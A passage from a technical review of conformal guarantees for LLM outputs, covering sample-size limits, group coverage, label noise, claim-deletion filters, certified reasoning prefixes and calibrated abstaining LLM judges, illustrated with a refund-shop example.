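Relaxing the error target helped only a little. At a target of 30%, the best bound certified 16% of the combinations of model, dataset and score for finding names, 8% for question answering and 11% for multiple choice. At 40%, the figures were 28%, 13% and 19%. The order of the bounds also changed. At 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of all 179 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. When a yes-or-no error is fairly common, its variance is close to the maximum, so Bernstein gains little from measuring the variance, and its extra term still loosens the bound.

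Kotte considers such targets useful for triage, which seems right if a reviewer reads every output anyway and the gate only decides the order. A shop could hardly use them for customer replies, since up to 40% of the replies sent could be wrong. Once the target exceeds the model's error rate, the certificate may not require the gate to reject anything. The 72-billion-parameter model, which was wrong on 24% of the news task, met a 30% target by delivering every output.

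### Small samples and rare harms

The number of calibration cases, n, sets a second limit, even for a model that makes no mistakes. Conformal risk control requires (total loss + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most the target α. Even if the total loss is zero, α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5% for 199 cases. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases, and a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999. At these minimum sizes, the gate can't accept a fault in any of the cases. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the gate has to reject every output to keep the guarantee.

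These figures are for an average guarantee. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 takes about three times as many cases. To certify an error rate of at most 0.1%, for example, the shop needs 2,995 accepted replies without an error.

Suppose one reply in 10,000 reveals another customer's address. A random sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing no such leak. The shop could still certify that the overall rate of leaks is at most 0.1%, but this would be true without any filter, since the actual rate is 0.01%. To show that the filter stops nine leaks in ten, the shop could aim for an overall rate of one in 100,000, which takes 99,999 labelled replies. It could instead calibrate the miss rate on leaks alone. A 10% limit then needs at least nine real leaks, and finding nine means reading about 90,000 replies. (The same dilution happens inside a record, where errors in a rarely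 used tool-call field hardly move the average over all fields.)

The sample-size limit adds to the rate of failures that no threshold can prevent. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, sample several answers to each question and deliver a set that should contain a correct one. If none of the sampled answers is correct, no set drawn from them can succeed. Suppose this happens for 60 of 500 calibration questions. Li and colleagues put the minimum achievable risk at 60/501, or 12.0%, but their calibration rule also adds 1 for the new question, so the smallest target it can meet is 61/501, or 12.2%. The difference is the 1/(n + 1) above. More calibration questions would shrink that difference, but reducing the other 12 points would require a better model or more sampled answers.

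### Why an average can hide a failing group

A guarantee on the average error rate can hold while the gate fails badly for one group of customers. Suppose the shop sends 900 replies in English, of which 45 are wrong, and 100 in Welsh, of which 40 are wrong. The overall error rate is 8.5%, so the shop meets a 10% limit on delivered errors without any gate, but 40% of the Welsh replies are wrong. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

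Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without further assumptions, no method can give the ideal guarantee, one that holds for each individual input, unless its predictions are uselessly vague. For a numerical prediction, such a guarantee would require an interval that is infinitely long on average.

The same reasoning applies to a gate. Suppose the shop wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong reply to one exact customer message. The calibration set almost certainly doesn't contain that message, and nothing in it can rule out that the model always gets this particular message wrong. To be safe in that case, the gate may accept the reply at most 5% of the time, however well the model does on everything else. (Strictly, the theorem covers inputs that never repeat, such as continuous measurements. Long messages in free text come close.)

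In practice people assume that similar messages have similar error rates, which makes approximate guarantees possible as data accumulate. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites one method that instead assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution. The guarantee then depends on how well the assumption holds, and conformal prediction was meant to avoid that dependence.

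A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Raising average coverage to 99.5% achieves this. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of cases, fell in a single group with 10% of cases, that group's miss rate would be only 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution. The requirement is hard to meet because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of inputs, such as whichever ones the method happens to get wrong.

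Fixing the groups before calibration and giving each its own threshold does work, because the usual theorems then apply inside every group. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each one and use whichever gives the widest prediction interval. They show that this remains practical if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

But every group then needs its own calibration set. To limit false refusals to 1%, the shop needs at least 99 good replies in English and another 99 in Welsh. If a language accounts for 1% of good replies, a random sample would need about 9,900 good replies to yield 99 in that language. Sampling within the language takes much less work, if the shop can identify the language beforehand.

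High-probability guarantees also require more data when they must hold for many groups at once. If 20 groups each have an independent 10% chance of a bad threshold, the chance that at least one group gets a bad threshold is 88%. To keep that chance to at most 10%, each group has to pass at δ = 0.005. For a 5% limit on delivered errors, each group then needs 104 error-free accepted replies instead of 45.

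Separate thresholds also change who gets an answer. With a 10% limit for each language, the English replies need no gate, but the minimum abstention rate for Welsh is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, so at least a third of customers writing in Welsh would have to wait for a person. Waiting is better than getting a wrong reply, but the gate doesn't improve the model's Welsh.

### Errors in the labels

All of these theorems assume the calibration labels are correct. If an LLM judge supplies them, a 5% limit on errors means the judge would label at most 5% of accepted outputs as errors. The true error rate may be higher or lower, depending on which outputs the judge mislabels.

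Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the conversion. If the judge flags a share t of bad outputs and a share f of good ones, a true error rate of α appears as

f + (t − f)α.

If 8% of a system's outputs are bad, a lenient judge that flags 50% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones would flag 4.9% of all outputs. Taking that figure as the error rate would make the system appear to meet a 5% limit that it exceeds by 3 percentage points.

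Judges can also be too strict. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for audio-language models, compares an LLM judge with human reviewers on 500 responses. The judge labelled 43 safe responses unsafe and 3 unsafe ones safe, mostly because it reacted to the topic rather than the content. It flagged 98% of unsafe responses and 14% of safe ones. With this judge, a model with a true error rate of 5% would appear to fail 18% of the time, and a flawless model 14%. A guarantee based on these labels would be safe, but few systems could obtain it.

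Correcting for a judge's errors requires estimating t and f from human labels, and those estimates are uncertain, so Feng and colleagues widen the margin. Suppose the shop has 1,000 human labels and wants to certify a 5% limit, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a system that breaks it. By their formula, a system tested on the human labels alone has an even chance of passing if its true error rate is about 3.9%. Adding 10,000 labels from a judge that catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones raises that error rate to about 4.3%, so a slightly worse system has the same chance of passing. If the judge catches only 50% of bad outputs, the rate falls to about 3.1%, and the shop would do better to use the human labels alone.

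The judge may also be less reliable on outputs that a gate has already accepted. If the judge and the gate's scorer miss similar kinds of errors, the bad outputs that pass the gate are the ones the judge is least able to recognise. The shop should therefore measure t and f on accepted outputs, even though bad examples are scarcest there.

*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise* (Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues, 2022) proves that if random label errors tend to raise the calibration scores, prediction sets still contain the true label at least as often as promised. One of its experiments calibrated an image classifier on a single annotator's labels, which differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. The prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, against a target of 90%, but were larger than sets calibrated on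 clean labels.

For a gate, the equivalent cost is more abstention. If 5% of accepted outputs are bad and reviewers randomly mislabel 10%, the apparent error rate is 14%, because far more good outputs get a "bad" label than the reverse. The calibration then chooses a stricter threshold than it needed. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims in image descriptions, demonstrates this by flipping calibration labels at random and measuring errors against the true ones:

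| Labels flipped | True error on test data | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77.1% |

*SCOPE* reports the same pattern for four LLM judges on three benchmarks. With up to 20% of calibration labels flipped, the true error rate stayed below the 10% target. As the noise grew, the error rate fell and the gate accepted fewer verdicts.

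When faults are rare, random labelling mistakes can make a gate nearly useless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are bad and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. Then 68 replies are labelled bad, of which 19 are actually bad and 49 are good. To reject 90% of the 68, the gate has to reject at least 42 of the 49 good replies. Because those 49 are a random sample of all good replies, the gate would reject roughly 86% of good replies in general.

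The dangerous labeling errors are one-sided, as when reviewers overlook faults. If reviewers miss 30% of bad outputs and never mislabel a good one, an apparent error rate of 5% is really 7.1%. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, simulates a similar case with ten classes. Moving 5% of labels from the rarest classes to the most common one pushed coverage below its 90% target, whereas random flips raised it to about 94% for an ideal classifier. According to the paper, the first kind of noise is not uncommon in medicine, where an annotator is likely to label a rare abnormal case as normal.

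That example is hard to reconcile with the paper's original conclusion that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. The published version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), guarantees safety only when the noise makes labels more variable. Overlooking rare harms makes them less variable, since nearly every output ends up labelled "good", so people checking LLM outputs can't rely on this guarantee.

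Correcting for wrong labels requires some knowledge of the noise. The simplest correction subtracts the share of wrong labels from the target miss rate. If a prediction set misses the recorded label at most 5% of the time, and the recorded label is wrong at most 5% of the time, the set misses the true label at most 10% of the time. If 10% of labels are wrong, this correction reduces a 10% target to zero. Feldman and colleagues discuss a more general correction but doubt that it is very useful, because the size of the noise is hard to estimate without the true labels.

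Other methods lose less by making stronger assumptions. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the effect of noise on a continually updated threshold if the errors are uniformly random and their rate is known. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya, 2025) uses noisy labels to estimate the threshold that clean labels would have given. For the refund shop, a second, more careful review of a random sample of replies marked "good" would probably help more than either method, because it would measure how many faults the first reviewers missed.

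## Experiments on removing doubtful claims from answers

The gates described so far accept or reject a whole output. Rejecting a reply because one of its ten sentences is false also withholds the nine true ones from the customer. A guardrail can instead delete the doubtful statements and deliver the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) calibrated such a filter with conformal prediction in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* and called the method *conformal factuality*.

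### How the filter sets its threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. An LLM splits each answer into claims, which are short statements that someone can check separately.
2. A scorer gives every claim a confidence score.
3. For the calibration answers, people mark each claim true or false. Each answer then gets its own threshold, the lowest one that removes all its false claims. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none.
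4. The rank rule of split conformal prediction sorts these thresholds and picks the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. In use, the filter drops every claim that scores at or below the chosen threshold, and an LLM merges the rest into prose.

Suppose one of the refund shop's calibration replies makes five claims:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop accepts returns within thirty days | 0.95 | yes |
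| The refund goes to the card used for payment | 0.90 | yes |
| Return postage is free | 0.71 | no |
| The refund takes five working days | 0.62 | yes |
| The kettle must be in its original box | 0.40 | yes |

This reply's threshold is 0.71. It removes the false claim about postage, along with two true claims that scored lower.

The shop has nine such replies, with thresholds of 0, 0, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.56, 0.71 and 0.88. For α = 0.2, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the filter uses the eighth smallest threshold, 0.71. By exchangeability, a new reply's unknown threshold is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, so it is at or below 0.71 with at least 80% probability. When it is, the filter removes every false claim in the reply. For α = 0.1, the filter would use 0.88. For α = 0.05, the rule requires a tenth threshold, but there are only nine, so the filter has to delete everything.

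The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 80%, the whole answer contains no false claims. This is much stronger than guaranteeing that 80% of the claims are true. If an answer makes 25 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole answer is correct only 28% of the time. *IntroConformal* sets a weaker target by limiting the expected share of false claims among those the filter keeps. With a 10% limit, every ten-claim answer could still contain a false claim.

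*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the confidence score estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong and is available for every answer, while the true-or-false labels come from comparing claims with a reference answer. If the score is inaccurate, the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more true claims.

The splitting and merging steps around the filter can still cause errors. The proof assumes that merging neither adds nor removes claims, but an LLM does the merging, and a prompt telling it to add nothing doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Splitting can also separate a statement from its exception. If the filter keeps "you can return the kettle" and drops "unless you have used it", the answer may mislead the customer even though a reviewer marked both claims true.

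### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for every step. They took 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd-workers. Their best scorer generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported each claim.

| Dataset | Fully correct answers | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
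| FActScore (short biographies) | 30% → 80% | about half |
| NaturalQuestions (Google searches) | 78% → 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75% → 95% | about 10% for the first 15 points |

The starting levels are out of date because newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the relation between the columns is more lasting. The filter removed the most text from biographies, where GPT-4 made up the most.

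At α = 0.2, the filter removed around half of the claims from most biographies, rather than just emptying the hard answers and leaving the easy ones intact. It removed a birth date and some award nominations from the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his newspaper career and his books. It removed every claim from the biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the merged answer directed the reader to a search engine.

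Over 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test halves, the average share of fully correct answers closely matched the target. The standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Part of this variation comes from the test halves, since each half had only 25 answers, but a filter calibrated once on 25 answers is still likely to miss the target by several points.

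Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser target, under which an answer passes if, for example, at least 70% of its remaining claims are true. Deleting a true claim can lower that share, so they required the condition to hold at every stricter threshold too. The looser target kept some text from being deleted, but they describe the gains as small.

### Thresholds that depend on the topic

A single threshold guarantees the error rate only on average, so filtered replies on one topic can be much worse than the rest, as with the shop's replies in Welsh.

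*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt. The aim, according to the summary in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), is a guarantee that holds across subgroups of prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses a simpler method, calibrating each group separately.

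A stricter threshold for a hard topic can leave almost nothing to read. Cherian and colleagues therefore also let the promised probability vary. For a difficult topic such as import duty, the filter might keep most claims and label the reply as having a 60% chance of being free of errors, instead of deleting nearly everything to reach 80%. In their demonstration, the filter kept most claims and issued probabilities as low as 50%. This is more accurate than promising a uniform 80% that fails on hard topics. But a customer can do little with a reply that has a 50% chance of containing a false claim, so the shop would probably send such replies to a person.

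Their other improvement, *conditional boosting*, runs the calibration procedure while training the scorer and adjusts the scorer so that more claims stay in the answer under the same guarantee.

### Keeping a chain of reasoning intact

Deleting claims one by one works for biographies, where facts such as a birth date and a job title do not depend on each other. It works less well for calculations, because a step often makes no sense without the steps before it.

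Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a model that had to find two unknown coordinates, p and q, on a straight line. It worked out the slope in two ways, set the results equal and correctly found p = 8. It then made an arithmetic error and got q = −16.5 instead of −21.5. The claim-by-claim filter removed the false value but also one of the two slopes. The next line still read "setting these equal", although only one slope remained.

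The method therefore requires every remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the earlier ones it relies on. At each possible threshold, the filter removes the risky claims, then any claim that depends on a removed one. For each calibration answer, the method finds the most lenient threshold at which the remaining text is coherent and correct, as are the shorter versions left by stricter thresholds. The usual rank rule then uses these thresholds to choose the one applied to new answers.

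On GPT-4's answers to the MATH problems, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the filtered answers met this stricter standard, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% of the answers met it. A simpler version ran the original filter first and then deleted the claims left without support. This version was more conservative than the user had requested, because its calibration did not account for the second round of deletions.

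The intact reasoning was also a better starting point for another attempt. GPT originally got 28% of the problems wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it the filtered solutions and asked it to fill in the gaps:

| α used by the filter | Errors after coherent filtering | Errors after claim-by-claim filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

The strictest setting separates the methods most, presumably because claim-by-claim filtering then leaves scattered fragments that are hard to build on.

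The method's weak point is its graph of how claims depend on each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) is only partly right to object that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. If people judge each filtered text as a whole, the guarantee holds however bad the graph is, and a bad graph only causes more text to be removed. Labelling single claims and relying on the graph for the rest takes less work, but then a missing link can make an incoherent text count as correct. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, and for biographies it produced nonsensical ones with circular dependencies.

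### Training the scorer through the filter

Scoring a claim by how often it reappears in the model's other answers penalizes unusual but valid reasoning. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a correct 12-step solution based on Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots. The model rarely used that technique in its other answers, so key steps scored zero and the graph-based filter deleted all 12 steps.

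They replaced the count with a small trained scorer, a logistic regression on up to 30 features such as a claim's position, its links in the graph and its consistency with earlier steps. Because the filter's yes-or-no decisions provide no gradient for training, they trained the scorer on a smooth approximation of the whole procedure. They then put the trained scorer into the original filter, where the conformal guarantee still applies. With the new scorer, the filter kept nine of the twelve steps in the Vieta solution.

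On 202 MATH problems solved by GPT-5-mini, the trained scorer kept 1.76 claims per problem at α = 0.03, 141% more than the 0.73 kept using the count, but the share of correct outputs fell up to half a percentage point short of the 97% target. For α between 0.05 and 0.08, the filter met its targets and kept 60–105% more claims than with the count. A classifier trained to label claims accurately, without the filter applied during training, kept almost no claims at strict settings.

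Even the better figure is low. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims, so the filter deleted about three quarters of the text. GPT-5-mini solved 81% of the problems without any error, so a 19% error limit would have required no filter. To meet a 3% limit, the filter had to remove the errors from about five in six of the faulty solutions, and it could not distinguish faulty solutions from correct ones well enough to leave the correct ones intact. At α = 0.02 and below, it deleted all of the text.

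On the second dataset, FELM, which has shorter answers, the trained scorer met nine of its ten targets. At six of those nine, it kept more claims than the count did.

### Certifying the beginning of a solution

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) do not use the graph in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*. Their method, CROP, scores the steps of a solution in order and keeps the longest opening run of steps whose risk scores are all at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 if that run contains an error and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold never lengthens the run, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control applies directly.

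In one example, James has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model correctly calculated that he had 90 cards at the start and 32 water cards after the loss. It then added 14 to 90 and got 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the two steps before it. A second model continued from there, found the right total of 96 and correctly answered that 33% of the cards were water cards.

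With a 5% limit on the chance of an error in the kept part, CROP kept 97.2% of all steps on a set of arithmetic problems. A gate that accepted or rejected whole solutions kept 95.8% at the same limit. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, CROP kept 81.6% and the gate kept 77.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Cheung and colleagues then gave four repair models the question with the certified opening, the question alone, the full solution, or whatever passed the whole-solution gate. The certified opening produced the most correct final answers in five of eight model-dataset combinations, beating the best alternative by up to 5.5 points. Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with it on both datasets. A Llama model had written the original solutions, and seeing part of one may have led Llama 3.1 back to the same mistake.

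For solutions that contained an error, repair accuracy depended on where CROP stopped. When it stopped right before the first error, accuracy was about 20 points higher than with the full solution and 6 points higher than with the question alone. When the opening included an error, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone. The limit on how often this happens is therefore useful to a repair system, but it does not cover the repair model's final answer.

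A scorer's AUROC did not fully predict how much text CROP would keep. AUROC measures ranking across all steps, but one high score on a correct early step is enough to cut off everything after it. Teams choosing a scorer should compare the length of the certified openings at the same limit.

### When an empty answer counts as correct

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so all the whole-answer guarantees above count it as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how much this makes the results look better in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the LLM receives reference documents along with the question.

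They propose four measures to report alongside the usual share of answers without false claims:

- the *non-empty rate*, the share of answers that keep at least one claim
- *non-vacuous empirical factuality*, the share of non-empty answers without a false claim
- *sufficient correctness*, the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question
- *conditional sufficient correctness*, the same share among answers that had enough information before filtering

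Suppose a filter removes every claim from 60 of 100 answers, and 30 of the other 40 are free of false claims. The standard measure counts the 60 empty answers as correct, so it gives 90%. The non-empty rate is 40%, and only 75% of the non-empty answers are free of false claims. Overall and delivered error rates differ in the same way when a system rejects answers instead of emptying them.

Chen and colleagues found that filters kept few of the true claims at high target levels, whichever scorer they used. An answer can be useless because the filter deleted needed information or because the LLM never supplied it, and conditional sufficient correctness separates these two causes. On the mathematics and search questions, it was clearly higher than the unconditional figure, so some answers were useless because the LLM had left out information that a filter cannot add.

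Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters rated claims as well as the version with 32 billion. Asking the model for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several ratings helped. Asking it to reason step by step did not reliably improve the results.

On biographies, the best small entailment model, which has 184 million parameters and checked each claim against the whole reference document, matched or beat these LLM scorers. Chen and colleagues report that it used more than 100 times less computation. For one pass over 2,000 tokens, however, their own estimates show only about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b. The larger figure presumably includes repeated LLM ratings, since five ratings per claim would bring the factor to about 147.

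On 1,050 mathematics problems, the LLM scorers kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty than the entailment models did, probably because an entailment model can match a birth date to a sentence in a biography, but a step in a calculation usually doesn't appear in the reference. The experiments supplied a reference sufficient to answer every question, but an entailment model connected to a real search engine will sometimes receive the wrong document and reject true claims for lack of support.

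(GPT-5 nano supplied the truth labels and agreed with each of two students on about 77% of a sample of claims, so the measured rates carry that label error. Separate tests with mismatched calibration data and planted false claims broke the guarantee.)

### Returning several answers instead

Deletion can't help when the answer is a single fact. If the customer asks when the refund will arrive and the date is doubtful, removing it leaves nothing. One alternative is to change how the LLM generates answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples from the answers whose claims, scored together, are above a calibrated threshold. These answers were more useful than those from a deletion filter, especially where claims depended on one another. The method has difficulty when the LLM almost never produces a high-scoring answer, because calibration requires estimating how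 often it does.

Another option is to deliver a set of candidate answers that probably includes a correct one. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) calls this goal "conformal factuality" too. Unlike a filtered answer, which should contain nothing false, a candidate set may consist mostly of false answers as long as one is right.

The two-step method *SAFER* first calibrates how many answers to sample for each question. Suppose the shop has 500 calibration questions and wants at most 5% of questions to be left without a correct candidate. With six samples each, 20 questions (4%) have no correct candidate. The exact binomial upper limit on that rate at δ = 0.05 is 5.8%, so six samples are not enough. With seven, 16 questions (3.2%) have none and the upper limit is 4.8%, so the sampling budget is seven.

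If the upper limit still exceeds the target at the largest number of samples allowed, *SAFER* abstains on all questions at that risk level, because the calibration shows that sampling fails to find a correct answer for too many questions, but not which ones. An earlier method, TRON, assumed that sampling would always find a correct answer eventually. With a 3% target on trivia questions, it left more than 6% of them without a correct candidate for one of the models.

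The second step removes doubtful candidates using a threshold set by conformal risk control. The threshold is calibrated only on questions that have a correct candidate within the budget, and filtering removes every correct candidate for at most a share β of such questions. If sampling fails for at most a share α of questions, the final set lacks a correct answer for at most α + β − αβ of them, or 14.5% with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. On the trivia questions, five open models had average error rates between 12.5% and 13.8%. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, filtering at β = 0.10 reduced the average set from 7.9 candidates to 5.5.

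Five or six candidates are useful to a program that can test each one, or to an employee who can look up the right date. A customer who receives five refund dates still doesn't know when the money will arrive. These experiments also define correctness loosely. By default, an answer passes if an automatic measure rates its similarity to the reference at 0.6 or more. An answer that differs from the reference only in the date could easily pass, so a shop would need a stricter test before relying on the guarantee.

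## Experiments on judge models that may abstain

A reply about a refund can be true in every sentence and still not answer the customer's question. To catch faults like this, which can't be found by checking each claim separately, teams often ask a second LLM, known as a *judge*, to assess the whole reply.

### How a judge becomes a gate

The refund shop might give its judge the customer's message, the returns policy, the draft reply and a rubric that describes what each score means. A reply gets a 5 if it answers everything and agrees with the policy, a 4 if it leaves out something minor, a 3 if the customer would have to write again, and less if it is wrong. The shop sends replies that score at least 4. If a reply scores lower, the LLM that drafted it gets the judge's comments and tries again, and after two failed attempts an employee takes over.

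This is an ordinary gate, and the cut-off of 4 is as much a guess as the toolkits' default thresholds. A five-point scale also allows little adjustment. If 4 lets through too many bad replies, the only stricter cut-off is 5.

Other judges compare two answers and pick the better one, which is useful for choosing between two drafts or two versions of a model. Most experiments on abstention use these pairwise judges.

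### Good agreement on average, poor confidence on single cases

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers that three experts had each graded as wrong, partly right or right. For 36 judges, the scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Only 27 of those also agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, after a correction for chance. (The correction matters. Two people who each approve 90% of replies at random will agree on 82% of them.)

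Correlation is too lenient a test because it ignores a constant bias. A judge that scores every reply one point lower than people do still correlates perfectly with their scores. At a cut-off of 4, it rejects every reply that people gave a 4.

A judge's errors can all go in the same direction even when its agreement with human annotators is high. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a judge had to decide whether an LLM agent had declined to act, and it differed from the majority of three annotators on only 4 of 200 responses. In all four, the judge reported an abstention where the majority saw none. About a third of the responses were abstentions, so roughly 6% of the judge's "abstained" verdicts were wrong, and none of its other verdicts were. For a program that acts only on "abstained" verdicts, the relevant error rate is therefore the 6%, not the overall 2%.

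None of these figures shows which verdicts to doubt. That takes a useful confidence score, and the obvious ones are poor. In *Trust or Escalate*, GPT-4-turbo matched the annotators' majority on 76% of pairs of summaries. Its calibration error was about 20 percentage points, whether confidence came from token probabilities or from asking the model for a number. *SCOPE* measured how well the stated confidence of four open models separated right verdicts from wrong ones. In all twelve tests, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than chance.

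Newer judges are more accurate but still overconfident when they are wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25–41% of its wrong preferences. A gate set at 0.9 would accept all of these errors. For JEV, a cheap service that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text, the share was 12–21%. On free prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge they tested had accuracy close to chance but remained confident.

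Low confidence is a better sign of some biases than of others. When Li, Miao and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but only 3 of those verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Confidence was less useful against style bias. It separated JEV's right verdicts from its errors with an AUROC of 0.84 when the two answers were similar in style, but only 0.76 on pairs designed to mislead through style.

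### Selective judging and the cascade

In *selective judging*, the judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold chosen on human-labelled cases. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge or a person. The gate here accepts verdicts rather than replies, so it also accepts a confident verdict that a reply is bad. The aim is to limit the share of accepted verdicts that people disagree with.

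Jung, Brahman and Choi introduced a guarantee of this kind for LLM judges in *Trust or Escalate*. A verdict is correct if it matches the majority of human annotators. The method tests thresholds from strict to lenient, as in *Learn then Test*, and its guarantee holds with high probability. For a 90% agreement target with δ = 0.10, a judge that accepts 280 calibration cases may disagree with the human majority on at most 21 of them, or 7.5%.

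The confidence score comes from *simulated annotators*. For each of five real annotators, the method writes a prompt containing five of that person's past decisions. The judge uses each prompt to predict what that annotator would choose, and the method averages the five probabilities. If the probabilities for summary A are 95%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 30%, the judge picks A with a confidence of 72%. Simulated annotators reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on the summaries from 20 points to 4.

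When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' decisions with random ones, the calibration error still fell to 8 points, so about three quarters of the improvement came from varying the prompt and averaging rather than from imitating the annotators. The real decisions mattered more for ranking, which a calibrated gate depends on, but the gain was small. AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.734 with random decisions and to 0.755 with real ones.

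The full system is a cascade. Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5-turbo receives the cases on which Mistral-7B abstains, and GPT-4-turbo receives those on which both abstain. Each judge's threshold is calibrated on the cases left by the earlier judges, and each judge is assigned a third of δ, so that the chance of any judge's guarantee failing stays below 10%.

Jung and colleagues calibrated on 500 cases (392 for the small Auto-J benchmark) and repeated the experiment for 1,000 random splits of the data. TL;DR contains summaries of online posts, and the other two datasets contain chatbot answers. Each cell shows the acceptance rate, then the share of runs in which agreement with people reached the target.

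| Method | TL;DR, 90% target | Chatbot Arena, 85% target | Auto-J, 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100%; 0% | 100%; 0% | 100%; 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold equal to the target | 89.6%; 42.0% | 95.2%; 0.1% | 72.0%; 2.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold tuned without a margin | 57.7%; 47.5% | 60.9%; 54.4% | 42.9%; 56.5% |
| Calibrated cascade | 55.7%; 90.8% | 63.2%; 91.0% | 42.6%; 90.2% |

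The method in the second row treats the model's confidence as accurate and sets the threshold at 0.90 for a 90% target. It almost never meets that target on the chatbot answers. The tuned threshold meets the target about half the time, as expected of a rule that aims exactly at it. Only the cascade misses the target no more often than its δ of 0.10 allows, and it abstains on between 37% and 57% of cases to do so.

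(The 42.0% looks too high. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4-turbo agrees with people on at most 79% of TL;DR pairs. A gate that accepts 89.6% of such pairs can't get above 88% agreement, even if it withholds only wrong verdicts. Perhaps the two tests used different samples. If not, trusting the model's confidence is even worse than the table suggests.)

Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many annotators it simulates. On Chatbot Arena at the 85% target, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one simulated annotator, it cost a third less than GPT-4, and the acceptance rate fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

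Li, Miao and colleagues tested a cascade of current models in which JEV judges first and GPT-6 decides the pairs JEV is unsure about. On 1,610 pairs, with a threshold fixed beforehand, JEV abstained on 31%. The cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new and harder sets of tasks, JEV abstained on 74% of pairs, and the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy at three quarters of the cost. But GPT-6 never abstains in this cascade, so there is no bound on how often the final verdict disagrees with people.

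### Learning a better confidence score

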